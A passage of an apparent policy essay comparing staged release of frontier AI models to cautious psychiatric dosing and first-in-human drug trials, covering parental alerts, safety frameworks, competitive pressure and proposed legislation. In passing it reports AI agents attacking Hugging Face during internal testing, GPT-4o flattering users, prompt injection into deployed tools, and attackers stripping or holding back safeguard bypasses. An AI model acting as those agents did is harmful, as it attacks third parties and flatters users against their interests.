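3. If they find them, OpenAI notifies the parent by text, email or push notification and suggests sources of help.

OpenAI also tells the parent if it bans the teenager's account over conversations about violence. Parents cannot read the conversations. Alerts are on by default, though CTV News' *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teen safety* reported at launch that parents could opt out. Adults can use a separate feature, Trusted Contact, to choose one person whom OpenAI may notify of a serious concern about suicide.

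In early psychosis care, the family usually warns the clinic. With ChatGPT, OpenAI warns the family, but only about acute danger, which corresponds to the last row of the young woman's plan or later. A parent may see a child sleeping badly and avoiding friends but know nothing about the conversations, while OpenAI has the conversations but can't see the child. Slow harms, such as growing reliance on a chatbot for company, may become clear only when someone combines both kinds of information, which the alerts don't do.

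OpenAI's help page doesn't give the rates of false alarms and missed cases. An invented example shows why the human reviewers matter. Suppose 100 of 100,000 linked teenagers are in acute danger in a given month, and the software flags 90% of them and 1% of the others. It would flag 1,089 teenagers, more than 90% of them wrongly. If reviewers then judge 95% of the flagged cases correctly, the parents of about 135 teenagers get an alert, and nearly two thirds of those alerts are correct. The parents of about 15 teenagers in danger get no alert.

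Teenagers lose privacy in exchange for this accuracy. In the example, strangers look at messages from about 1,000 teenagers who were not in danger. Teenagers may also stop confiding in the chatbot or unlink their accounts. They can unlink at any time, although OpenAI then tells the parent. People who expect a bad reaction have a reason to hide the signs that the system depends on. Bhaduri and colleagues describe a similar problem in a case scenario about Marcus, a patient who stopped his medication because of side effects and hid this from his case manager because he feared a higher dose or a return to hospital.

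Clinics reduce this risk by agreeing on the plan with the patient beforehand. The young woman's parents tell her before they call the team. Orygen also tells clinicians not to provide family support automatically where there is a history of abuse or neglect. OpenAI's help page describes no similar check before an alert goes out. A teenager can avoid the problem by not linking accounts, but may find it hard to refuse a controlling parent.

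### Supporting safe use: settings and instructions

Linked parents can also set "quiet hours", when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and turn individual features on or off. Voice, image generation, memory, a web browser that ChatGPT can operate, and internet access for the code it runs are all on by default. A family that wanted to start low would have to turn them off and reintroduce them one at a time. OpenAI does start cautiously with content, by turning on extra filters for linked teenagers.

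Other users mostly rely on release notes and system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models. These help researchers compare models, but an ordinary user can't learn what to watch for from a sycophancy score of 0.052. A former patient quoted by Bhaduri and colleagues complained about having to learn about a drug from "that little pamphlet in the box" instead of face to face, and a release note is easier to miss than a pamphlet.

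A more useful note, modelled on what families learn, would explain what has changed, what problems might follow, what to do about them and where to report them. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it might have included a warning to be suspicious if ChatGPT praised a risky plan. But OpenAI could not have written that warning because it had not yet recognised the problem. Education helps people watch for known harms but prepares them much less well for new ones.

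### Helping institutions prepare

Software maintainers may benefit from advance warning more than any other group, because they can fix a flaw before attackers use it. In Project Glasswing, though, the warnings came faster than maintainers could patch the flaws. Clinics give relatives a list of warning signs, a person to call and often a peer worker whose own family has been through the same experience. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, also need help with the repairs as well as the warning.

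Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that staff and others who operate the systems on their behalf have sufficient "AI literacy". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a weaker version, under which the Commission and national governments would encourage companies to provide AI literacy training. Both versions cover people who work with AI, not the parents or friends of chatbot users, and neither requires companies to show that the training reduces harm.

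### Who agreed to the new model?

A patient should hear about a drug's likely benefits and side effects before taking it, and can usually refuse. Bhaduri and colleagues acknowledge that hearing about weight gain, sedation and dulled thinking may alarm young people, but insist that they need to know to make a decision. Doctors can sometimes treat a patient without consent if the patient is in danger.

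AI users often have no such choice. OpenAI changed GPT-4o while people were already using it, and it tests updates on small groups before a full launch. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. Agreeing to general terms of service is a poor substitute for consenting to a particular change, especially if the user can't keep the old version.

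A right to refuse would not always make people safer, though. GPT-4o was the more sycophantic of the two models, so some of the users who demanded it back may have wanted the flattery. Developers would also have to keep old models running, with any security flaws they have. And the right would protect only users, while AI agents can also harm people who have never used the product.

A developer can ask users for consent and still run a fair test. Patients in randomised trials agree to take part before they are assigned a treatment, and a developer could ask for volunteers and then randomise them. Volunteers may differ from other users, which makes the results harder to generalise, but the comparison between the groups stays fair. The first testers of Claude for Chrome had joined a waiting list, so asking is practical for some pilots. Asking permission for every small update would probably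 teach people to click "agree" without reading. It makes more sense to ask when a model gains the power to act on its own, or when the way it behaves towards users changes substantially.

### When education becomes an excuse

A company that offers warnings and parental settings may later blame the people who ignored them. Parents are in a poor position to take on that responsibility because they can't inspect the model and may not understand the settings. Even in the clinic, Bhaduri and colleagues tell staff to address any undue pressure families feel about monitoring a patient.

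The trials do not support shifting responsibility in this way. The programmes that Claxton and colleagues reviewed were added to standard care, and nearly all patients in such studies also had professional treatment, so the results are not evidence for educating users instead of fixing a product. Utah does not let Nolla use its terms of service to escape liability. Under a similar rule, a developer could warn its users as clearly as possible without gaining a legal excuse.

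## What does pressure to release do to the schedule?

Competition gives each developer a reason to spend less time watching a new model before a wide release, even when all of them would prefer a slower pace. The public evidence is patchy but fits this account, although OpenAI says it has also paused work on its strongest models. Clinics work under pressure too, but a doctor who starts with a low dose rarely loses patients to one who moves faster.

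### Two companies and a waiting period

Suppose companies A and B finish similar models at the same time. Each can watch its early users for 12 weeks or four before the full release. The market is worth 100, and they split it equally if they choose the same schedule. If one releases earlier, it takes 15 from the other. Each shortened stage also makes a serious accident more likely, and this added risk costs each company 10, because an accident would hurt both through lost trust, lawsuits or harsh new laws.

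| | B watches for 12 weeks | B watches for 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **A watches for 12 weeks** | A 50, B 50 | A 25, B 55 |
| **A watches for 4 weeks** | A 55, B 25 | A 30, B 30 |

Whatever B does, A earns 5 more by choosing four weeks, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose four weeks and end up with 30 each, when they could have had 50 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, but the result only requires a company's gain from going first (15) to be larger than its own share of the extra risk (10). The table leaves out harm to everyone else.

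Companies that compete repeatedly can have a reason to wait. If A releases early once and B responds by releasing early from then on, A gains 5 now and loses 20 at every later release. Waiting is then worthwhile for A as long as each release has at least a 20% chance of being followed by another that matters as much. But this requires B to see what A did, and outsiders rarely know how long a company tested a model. A company would also care little about later releases if it expected one coming model to decide the competition permanently.

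### Has testing become shorter?

In the best-known account, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its new models for dangerous abilities. Testers had months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months in. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts may be accurate, since automation allows more tests per day. But it helps much less with an ability that people discover only after weeks of trying things out.

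The faster pace of releases is better documented, but it doesn't prove that anyone cut a stage short, because a company can monitor one model while it builds the next. Still, with a new Opus model about every eight weeks in 2026, a 12-week stage would mean Anthropic was giving most customers a model it had already surpassed.

OpenAI has also slowed down. In August 2026, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which describes new safeguards as guiding the pace of development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary written with AI assistance, OpenAI also says it temporarily stopped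 training and testing its strongest models to improve their safety and security, and that this weakened its competitive position.

So a developer under pressure can still stop. If the Hugging Face attack prompted the pause, the pause fits the two-company example, because after an accident a company may decide that its own share of the risk is larger than the gain from going first. Pauses would then be most likely after the harm that the observation stage should have prevented.

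### Rules that depend on rivals

Most leading AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

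Some of these conditions depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy at the time contained a similar clause. The rationale was that if a rival had already created a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it by lowering its own safeguards.

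That reasoning holds for only some harms. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will choose the least protected model, so strict safeguards on one model achieve less once an equivalent model with weaker safeguards is available. But people are exposed to flattery and emotional reliance through the model they actually use, so a rival's more flattering chatbot doesn't make another company's flattery less harmful. A clause limited to misuse would be much easier to defend.

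Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards could weaken collectively over time. Two companies that each promise to be no worse than the other can both keep that promise while lowering their standards.

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as a pause. The scores are based on written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its commitments. But vague commitments are easy to reinterpret under pressure, and outsiders will struggle to show that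 a company has broken one.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety framework, replacing its promise to stop training a model if it could not have adequate safeguards ready with a promise of regular public reports on risk. It argued that a pause by one company would achieve little while others carried on. In August OpenAI began rewriting its own framework after signs that its model Astra was approaching the highest threshold for cyberattack ability.

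Astra then crossed that threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Crossing the threshold triggered stronger safeguards, so a limit set in advance did affect what the company had to do. The rewrite may well make the rules stricter. Even so, a clinic that revised its stopping rule just as a patient's blood count approached the red range would need to explain the timing carefully.

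It is also unclear who at OpenAI now applies the rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains.

### Who can object?

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The company gave no further details.

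Korbak says the reason he heard for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three fear that the way OpenAI communicated the firings has discouraged open disagreement.

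Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company that holds details of serious security flaws has good reasons to punish careless sharing. But on either account, OpenAI itself investigated the case, judged it and chose the penalty. The people best placed to notice that a stage is too short usually work for the company that would gain from shortening it, and they may stay silent if they think they could be fired for objecting.

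Few frameworks give such people someone independent to turn to. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero.

### The case for releasing sooner

While a developer waits to release a model, people who could have used it for medicine, research or ordinary work have to do without it. Suppose a new model arrives every eight weeks and each is worth 5% more to its users than the last. If every developer waited 12 weeks, new models would still arrive every eight weeks, but users would always be one and a half models behind and would lose about 7% of the value they could have had. Some people would lose much more than this average, such as a patient who dies before the newer model helps to find a treatment.

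Society may reasonably accept a 7% loss in exchange for an earlier warning of harm. But a company that waited while its rivals did not would be selling a product 7% less valuable than theirs, and could lose far more than 7% of its customers. Developers may therefore be right that waiting alone would be ruinous, even if the loss would be fairly small if they all waited.

Defenders also need strong models before attackers have them. Project Glasswing's partners found about 180 serious security flaws a day in their first eight weeks, and each week without access would have left those flaws open longer. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, but a weaker one for a quick public release, which gives attackers the model too. It is especially weak when maintainers already have more flaws than they can fix.

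Open-weight models limit what waiting can achieve. The best ones are some months behind the leading closed models, and nobody can withdraw them once they are released. If the gap is six months and a developer holds back a dangerous ability for nine, the last three months give little protection against anyone willing to use the open model. Waiting could widen the gap if open-weight developers learn partly from the models that others release, but a single company can't count on that.

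Six months is still long enough for a 12-week stage, or for the 18 weeks when doctors monitor patients on clozapine most closely for blood disorders. The existence of open-weight models is a strong objection to withholding a capability for years, but a much weaker one to the stages that developers cut short, which last days or weeks.

### Is delay like untreated psychosis?

Doctors worry about how long psychosis goes untreated because patients who wait longer tend to do worse after treatment starts, although researchers dispute whether the delay is the cause. The patient who waits for the drug is already ill and is the same person who later benefits from it. Delaying an AI release, by contrast, mostly postpones a benefit without reducing it, and the people who wait may not be the ones whom caution protects.

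Software security is closer to the clinical case, because a flaw becomes more dangerous as attackers' tools improve. A defender who gets a strong model six months late may find that someone has already broken in. Trusted access could meet defenders' urgent need while the general release keeps to its slower schedule, much as a benzodiazepine can calm an agitated patient while the antipsychotic dose is raised slowly.

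A slow start is also a proportionally longer delay for developers than for doctors. In the clinic, it adds only days to a delay that has often lasted months, while a 12-week observation stage is longer than the gap between two Opus models. Developers can't dismiss that added time as trivial, even if doctors might.

### Pressure in the clinic

Psychiatrists also have reasons to hurry. A frightened or agitated patient in a crowded emergency department may need to calm down within the hour, which makes it tempting to use an antipsychotic as a sedative.

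Drug companies also apply pressure. In 2009 Eli Lilly pleaded guilty in the United States to promoting its drug olanzapine for dementia, a use regulators had not approved, and agreed to pay about $1.4 billion. The penalty came years after the promotion, too late to prevent it.

A licensing board can end the career of a doctor who prescribes recklessly, and an injured patient can sue. The doctor also owes a duty to the individual patient, whatever the hospital or the drug manufacturer would prefer. A hospital can dismiss a doctor who objects to its practices, but it can't take away the doctor's licence or cancel that duty. An AI safety researcher has no comparable licence, and the people at risk may be millions of strangers.

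Unlike the two companies in the example, a doctor gains almost nothing by going first. Reaching the target dose in one week instead of three does not draw patients away from other clinics. Licensing and liability therefore only have to restrain haste and carelessness, not outweigh a large commercial gain.

In other highly competitive industries, someone other than the competitors decides how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds and apply them differently. Some treat a threshold as a signal to stop, others as a signal to add safeguards and continue.

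### Proposed limits on pace

An effective rule would either make early release less profitable or remove the choice. In the example, any penalty above 5 for a shortened stage would make 12 weeks the better option for both companies. California already fines large developers for breaking their own frameworks, but the maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about an hour. Because the fine covers only a developer's own commitments, a developer can also avoid it by promising less.

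*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table adds three other proposals, and its last column is an interpretation.

| Proposal | Status | What it would do | Weakness as a brake |
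|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Put government evaluators inside companies, set safety standards, allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Require approval before an advanced model's release | Does not directly limit the pace of development |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | House bill | Rely on independent organisations to check models | No binding federal safety standards |
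| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems | A switch still needs a rule for when to use it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October, under revision | Let the government block models that threaten very large harm | Misses smaller and slower harms |
| International agreement | Research proposal | Halt dangerous advances but keep current safe uses | Rival governments must agree |

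Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would stop a company from choosing its release date on its own. If the regulator required 12 weeks of observation from everyone, neither company in the example could gain by choosing four. But the process could become a formality, or a way to favour companies with good political connections. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which began in July as a plan for uniform national standards, with duties that vary by the size of the developer.

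The draft SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The Center could also limit the inputs to development and require meaningful human oversight. A limit on growth would give companies less reason to hurry, because none could get far ahead while another was still watching its early users. It would also leave more time between models for the slower checks.

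That growth would be hard to measure because capability, like exposure, has no common unit. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A company could stay within the limit on those tests and still advance quickly in an ability they don't measure. Inputs such as computing power are easier to count, but researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount.

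The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would have covered an attack like the one on Hugging Face. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would apply almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. In that time, Anthropic could release nine more Opus models at its 2026 pace.

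The emergency power and the kill switch bill, announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), are both ways to stop a model once someone has recognised the danger. They do less to extend the time people have to look for it.

Developers also try to shape the rules. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, and sees the draft as a victory for the company's business interests. Anthropic called its proposals sensible but said after the criticism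 that it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary bans, but it would not have let the government block the GPT-4o update, because that update's harm was spread thinly over many people.

American laws have little effect on a developer that trains a model abroad and publishes its weights there. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose an international halt to dangerous advances. This would end the race instead of slowing it, but governments would face the two-company problem themselves, with national security at stake and much stronger reasons to cheat in secret than companies have.

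The nearest deadline might also reduce secrecy. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Companies could then learn how long their rivals had really tested a model, which they would need to know before agreeing to wait, but only if the auditors record and publish the length of each stage.

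## Where does the comparison break, and does another medical model fit better?

The biggest weakness in the comparison is that a doctor who follows "start low, go slow" is giving a known drug to a new patient, while a developer that releases a frontier model is giving something new to a whole society. Trials in which people take a drug for the first time are a better model for the earliest stages of a release, and monitoring of drugs already on the market is a better one for slow harms. No medical model accounts well for attackers who adapt or for a product that nobody can take back.

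### A known drug and an unknown agent

A developer often can't list the possible effects of a new model. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) describes this as a general difference between medicine and new technology. In clinical research, people usually know which effects are possible, even if they are unsure how likely they are. Some effects of a new technology are unknown until people use it.

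Developers can learn a good deal about a new AI model from the last one in its family, but it may still surprise them, as a new drug in a known family can. In 2016, a healthy volunteer in France died in the first human trial of a drug called BIA 10-2474. Researchers had already run a number of clinical trials of other drugs that block the same enzyme, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*.

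A finished model can also become more capable without any further training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists several ways to do this, such as running the model many times on the same task, letting it reason for longer, or connecting it to tools and a memory. Suppose a model writes a working cyberattack in 1% of attempts. Someone who runs 100 independent attempts and can check each one has a 63% chance of getting at least one that works:

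1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A developer that tested only single attempts would have measured a much weaker product than the one this person is using.

Van de Poel's argument suggests a better reply. He starts from a dilemma described by David Collingridge: people can still change a technology early on, when they don't know its effects, but it is hard to change by the time they do. Better prediction would still leave some surprises, so van de Poel recommends introducing the technology gradually, as an experiment on society, and using what people observe to improve it. His 16 conditions for doing this responsibly include monitoring, being able and willing to stop, and scaling up deliberately.

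On this view, small steps are more useful when the effects are unknown. But their purpose changes from finding the right amount to finding out what the product does, so the developer has to look for problems nobody anticipated.

### People who never took the drug

A patient who gets a drug's side effects usually gets its benefit too. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, describes the large-scale risks of AI as spread across whole populations, while developers and users get most of the rewards. Suppose that, for each user, a release brings that user a benefit of 10 but does 12 in harm to other people, for example through fraud. A trial that measures only users' experience would show a gain of 10 per user at every stage, even though the release does more harm than good.

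Each course of antibiotics may help one patient while adding slightly to the resistance that will harm others, so hospitals restrict some of these drugs. Doctors who prescribe antipsychotics rarely face such a trade-off, and "start low, go slow" includes no method for handling it.

Asking for consent doesn't solve the problem either. Van de Poel points out that nobody can identify everyone a new technology might affect. Even if they could, requiring everyone's consent would let any one person veto the technology, however much others would benefit. He instead proposes approval by democratically legitimate bodies, with protections for the minority: a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, extra protection for vulnerable people, a way to withdraw, and compensation for irreversible harm.

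Withdrawal is probably the hardest of these to offer. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work, where employees can't easily opt out of a system their employer has adopted. Potential victims of AI-assisted fraud can't opt out at all.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers change their methods when someone is looking for them, which a drug's side effects don't do. Tests before release therefore can't show what attackers will invent afterwards. According to 2025 figures from the security company CrowdStrike, cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026), attackers inserted malicious prompts into generative AI tools already in use at more than 90 organisations. They also exploited 42% of the software flaws in CrowdStrike's data before the flaws were publicly disclosed.

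Attackers can also wait for a larger stage, which may be the only reason a first stage sees few attacks. Suppose a technique for getting past a model's safeguards is worth 1 to a criminal during a small first stage and 100 after the full release, and using it early gives the developer a 50% chance of noticing and blocking it. A criminal who uses it early can expect 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51, while one who waits can expect 100, as long as nobody else finds the gap.

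Bacteria that evolve resistance are the closest medical parallel to attackers who adapt to an AI system's safeguards, but attackers can also find a gap during a limited release and wait until the wider release to exploit it. A developer can improve its chances of learning about gaps early by paying outsiders to report them. This attracts honest researchers, but probably not the criminals who gain most from waiting.

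### Copies that nobody can recall

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for infections, after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe* recounts that more than 100 people died before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), using nearly all its inspectors, retrieved the remaining 234 gallons.

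That recall came too late for many people, but it could succeed because the drug existed in a limited number of bottles. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can copy it in minutes, and no inspector could find every copy. Ansari adds that people can remove the safeguards inside such a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. A hosting platform's own safeguards can survive fine-tuning, but they only apply to people who keep using the platform.

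*Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* points out that if a new technology is a real experiment on society, someone should in principle be able to stop it. By that standard, a staged release is no longer an experiment once the model's weights are published, because no one can then stop it, however small the model's first audience was.

Doctors do sometimes give drugs that they can't take back. Some antipsychotics come as injections that last for weeks or months, so doctors normally check first that the patient tolerates the same drug as tablets. A developer can similarly offer a model only on its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. This is a sensible precaution, but it reveals less than the tablets do, because a trial on the developer's servers can't show how the model will behave after strangers retrain it.

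### Withdrawing a model can also hurt

Withdrawing a model can have side effects of its own. When OpenAI briefly replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the change as an upgrade, but users protested the sudden loss of the older model. Some had built their work around it, and others wrote that they had lost a friend.

Tapering antipsychotics is a useful precedent for retiring AI models. A developer could announce a retirement well ahead, keep the old and new models available side by side for a while, and help people move their work and conversations. Nobody has shown that this protects chatbot users, but giving notice takes little effort.

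A developer can't always go slowly, though. If a model is helping attackers, every extra week of access does harm, and the developer may have to withdraw it at once, even from users who depend on it. Doctors face the same choice when a patient's white cell count falls dangerously low on clozapine, and they stop the drug even if it was the only one that worked. But the doctor knows who is losing the treatment and can arrange other care, while a developer with hundreds of millions of users mostly doesn't know which of them will struggle without the model.

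### Jumps between versions

A doctor who raises risperidone from 2 to 3 mg knows roughly how much stronger the effect will be, but a developer moving to the next version of a model may not know how much more capable it will be. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what an AI system can do only after its training, or even after its release.

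*Certified Safe* describes abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models, but notes that researchers dispute whether such jumps are real. A steady improvement can look like a jump when a task has many steps. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and the model must get every one right:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole job |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

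A seemingly modest improvement in success rate, from 95% to 99% per step, can turn a model that usually fails at a long job into one that usually finishes it. The difference matters a great deal if the job is breaking into a company's network. Developers can reduce such surprises by measuring single steps as well as whole jobs, and by testing partly trained versions, as *Certified Safe* recommends.

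The clinical rule also covers large changes. A doctor who switches a patient from risperidone to olanzapine doesn't start at the maximum dose, even if the patient did well on risperidone. A developer could likewise return a much stronger version of a model to the first stage of release. But several versions arrive each year, and it is hard in practice to decide which ones count as a new drug.

### Use before the first stage

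A drug has no effect on a patient before the first dose, but an AI model can already be writing code, running experiments and using the internet inside the company before any customer sees it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so the first stage of a public release would have come too late to prevent that attack.

Drug law suggests a remedy, because companies need permission before the first volunteer takes a drug, long before they sell it. *Certified Safe* would put the first checkpoint even earlier by requiring approval before a company trains a very large model. This would also protect against theft of the finished model. But *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a company could still use a model internally without telling the regulator.

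The EU's AI Act may already cover some of this. Ansari cites an analysis concluding that the Act applies to models used inside a company, with only narrow exceptions. But nobody has worked out in detail how a company should meet the Act's requirements while a model is running.

### Trials with the first human volunteers

Many of these differences arise because titration begins late in a drug's history. First-in-human trials begin much earlier, when nobody knows how people will react. They typically proceed like this:

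1. Researchers test the drug on cells and animals and use the results to choose a starting dose.
2. A small group of volunteers, often healthy, takes that dose.
3. The researchers review the results before the next group takes a higher one. This is dose escalation.
4. They stop for one person, for part of the trial or for the whole trial if a rule written in advance tells them to.

Two precautions slow this down further. In sentinel dosing, one person takes the drug before the rest of the first group. In staggering, researchers wait a set time between each person or small group and the next. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) describes how European guidance now covers both. The guidance changed after two disasters, the earlier of which showed that a low dose is not always enough.

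### Six volunteers in 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, a type of white blood cell. The German company TeGenero hoped it would treat autoimmune diseases and a blood cancer. Weekly doses of 50 mg per kilogram of body weight for four weeks seemed safe in monkeys. The first human dose was 0.1 mg per kilogram, 500 times smaller.

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men received the antibody TGN1412 at a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Within minutes they began to fall ill as their T cells released large amounts of cytokines, the chemicals immune cells use as signals. Several organs failed, and all six men went into intensive care (Attarwala 2010, *TGN1412*). They survived, but *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody research, reports that some had permanent injuries.

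The low dose failed because the company had judged it to be low from tests in monkeys. The drug's target on human T cells differed from the monkeys' in ways the researchers had not fully appreciated. The monkeys had released moderate amounts of cytokines, which in hindsight was a warning, and the company's documents mentioned the risk of a severe reaction.

The staff had also not waited long enough between volunteers. By the time the last man received his infusion, the first was already showing symptoms. If they had treated one man and waited until the next day, the other five would almost certainly have escaped harm.

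The British government asked a group under the scientist Gordon Duff to recommend changes. The group provisionally concluded that the animal studies had met the formal requirements but had not predicted a safe human dose, according to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*. Day (2006), in *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*, counts 22 recommendations. One was that similar trials should give the first dose to a single person and allow enough time for a reaction to develop before dosing anyone else (Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*).

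The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007 and revised it in 2017, after a volunteer died in the BIA 10-2474 trial. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* points out that the volunteer was in the part of the trial that tested repeated doses. The revision extended the guidance to repeated-dose trials. The table pairs later practice with possible counterparts for AI, which are inferences.

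| Problem in the trials | Later practice | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A fraction of the dose that seemed safe in animals was dangerous | Researchers also estimate the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people | Start with the least access that is useful, even if laboratory tests go well |
| Six men received the drug in quick succession | One person goes first, and the others wait | Run one agent, or supply one organisation, before many |
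| Staff were not ready for a reaction they had reason to fear | Researchers plan for known theoretical risks | Have people on call who can shut the system down |
| Repeated doses killed a volunteer | The guidance covers repeated doses as well as single ones | Test long, continuous use as well as single requests |

The first row matters most for AI. Developers often decide how widely to release a model by how well it did in tests, which is like starting from the dose that monkeys survived. If the tests missed something, even a large safety margin based on them may give no protection. Starting from the least access that would still be useful depends less on the tests.

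A company can get that question wrong too. Attarwala writes that TeGenero had also considered the smallest dose expected to have a biological effect. If so, its estimate was badly wrong, probably because the company relied too heavily on results from the same monkeys.

The newer rules are also less rigid than they sound. Britain's regulator accepts trials without sentinel dosing if the researchers can justify leaving it out, though Germany's regulator often asks for it in those cases. At a meeting about the revised guideline, 69 people voted on whether it was constructive or disruptive. None called it purely disruptive, and 51% called it both.

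### What one volunteer can show

Sentinel dosing would have worked in 2006 because the harm was fast and struck everyone. A single clean result is otherwise weak evidence. If a harm affects 30% of people, one volunteer has only a 30% chance of revealing it, and six have an 88% chance:

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

If one person takes a drug without a reaction, we can be 95% confident only that the drug doesn't harm more than 95% of people. One organisation using a new model safely for a week provides equally little evidence about rare accidents.

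Harms that develop slowly can go undetected through every stage. Attarwala describes fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. Animals had tolerated 100 times the human dose, and a pilot study of 43 patients lasting two to four weeks showed no liver damage at first examination. In the 13th week of the next trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but severe liver damage continued to appear. Five patients died, and two survived only after liver transplants. Like stopping the drug, rolling back an AI capability cannot undo damage already under way.

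AI developers have one advantage over these researchers, which is that they can run a system and ignore its output, whereas a drug has to enter someone's body before anyone knows what it does there. Clinical Leader (2026) outlines a four-phase framework for AI in healthcare, based on clinical trials. In the first phase, the tool runs in a controlled setting without influencing decisions about patients. This works well for a system that reads scans, since staff can compare its answers with the doctors' decisions, but less well for an agent, whose later steps depend on the results of its earlier ones.

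### Should AI have its own FDA?

In first-in-human trials, the developer still judges its own product. Drug approval gives that decision to a regulator, and the company may not legally sell the drug until the regulator is satisfied with the evidence.

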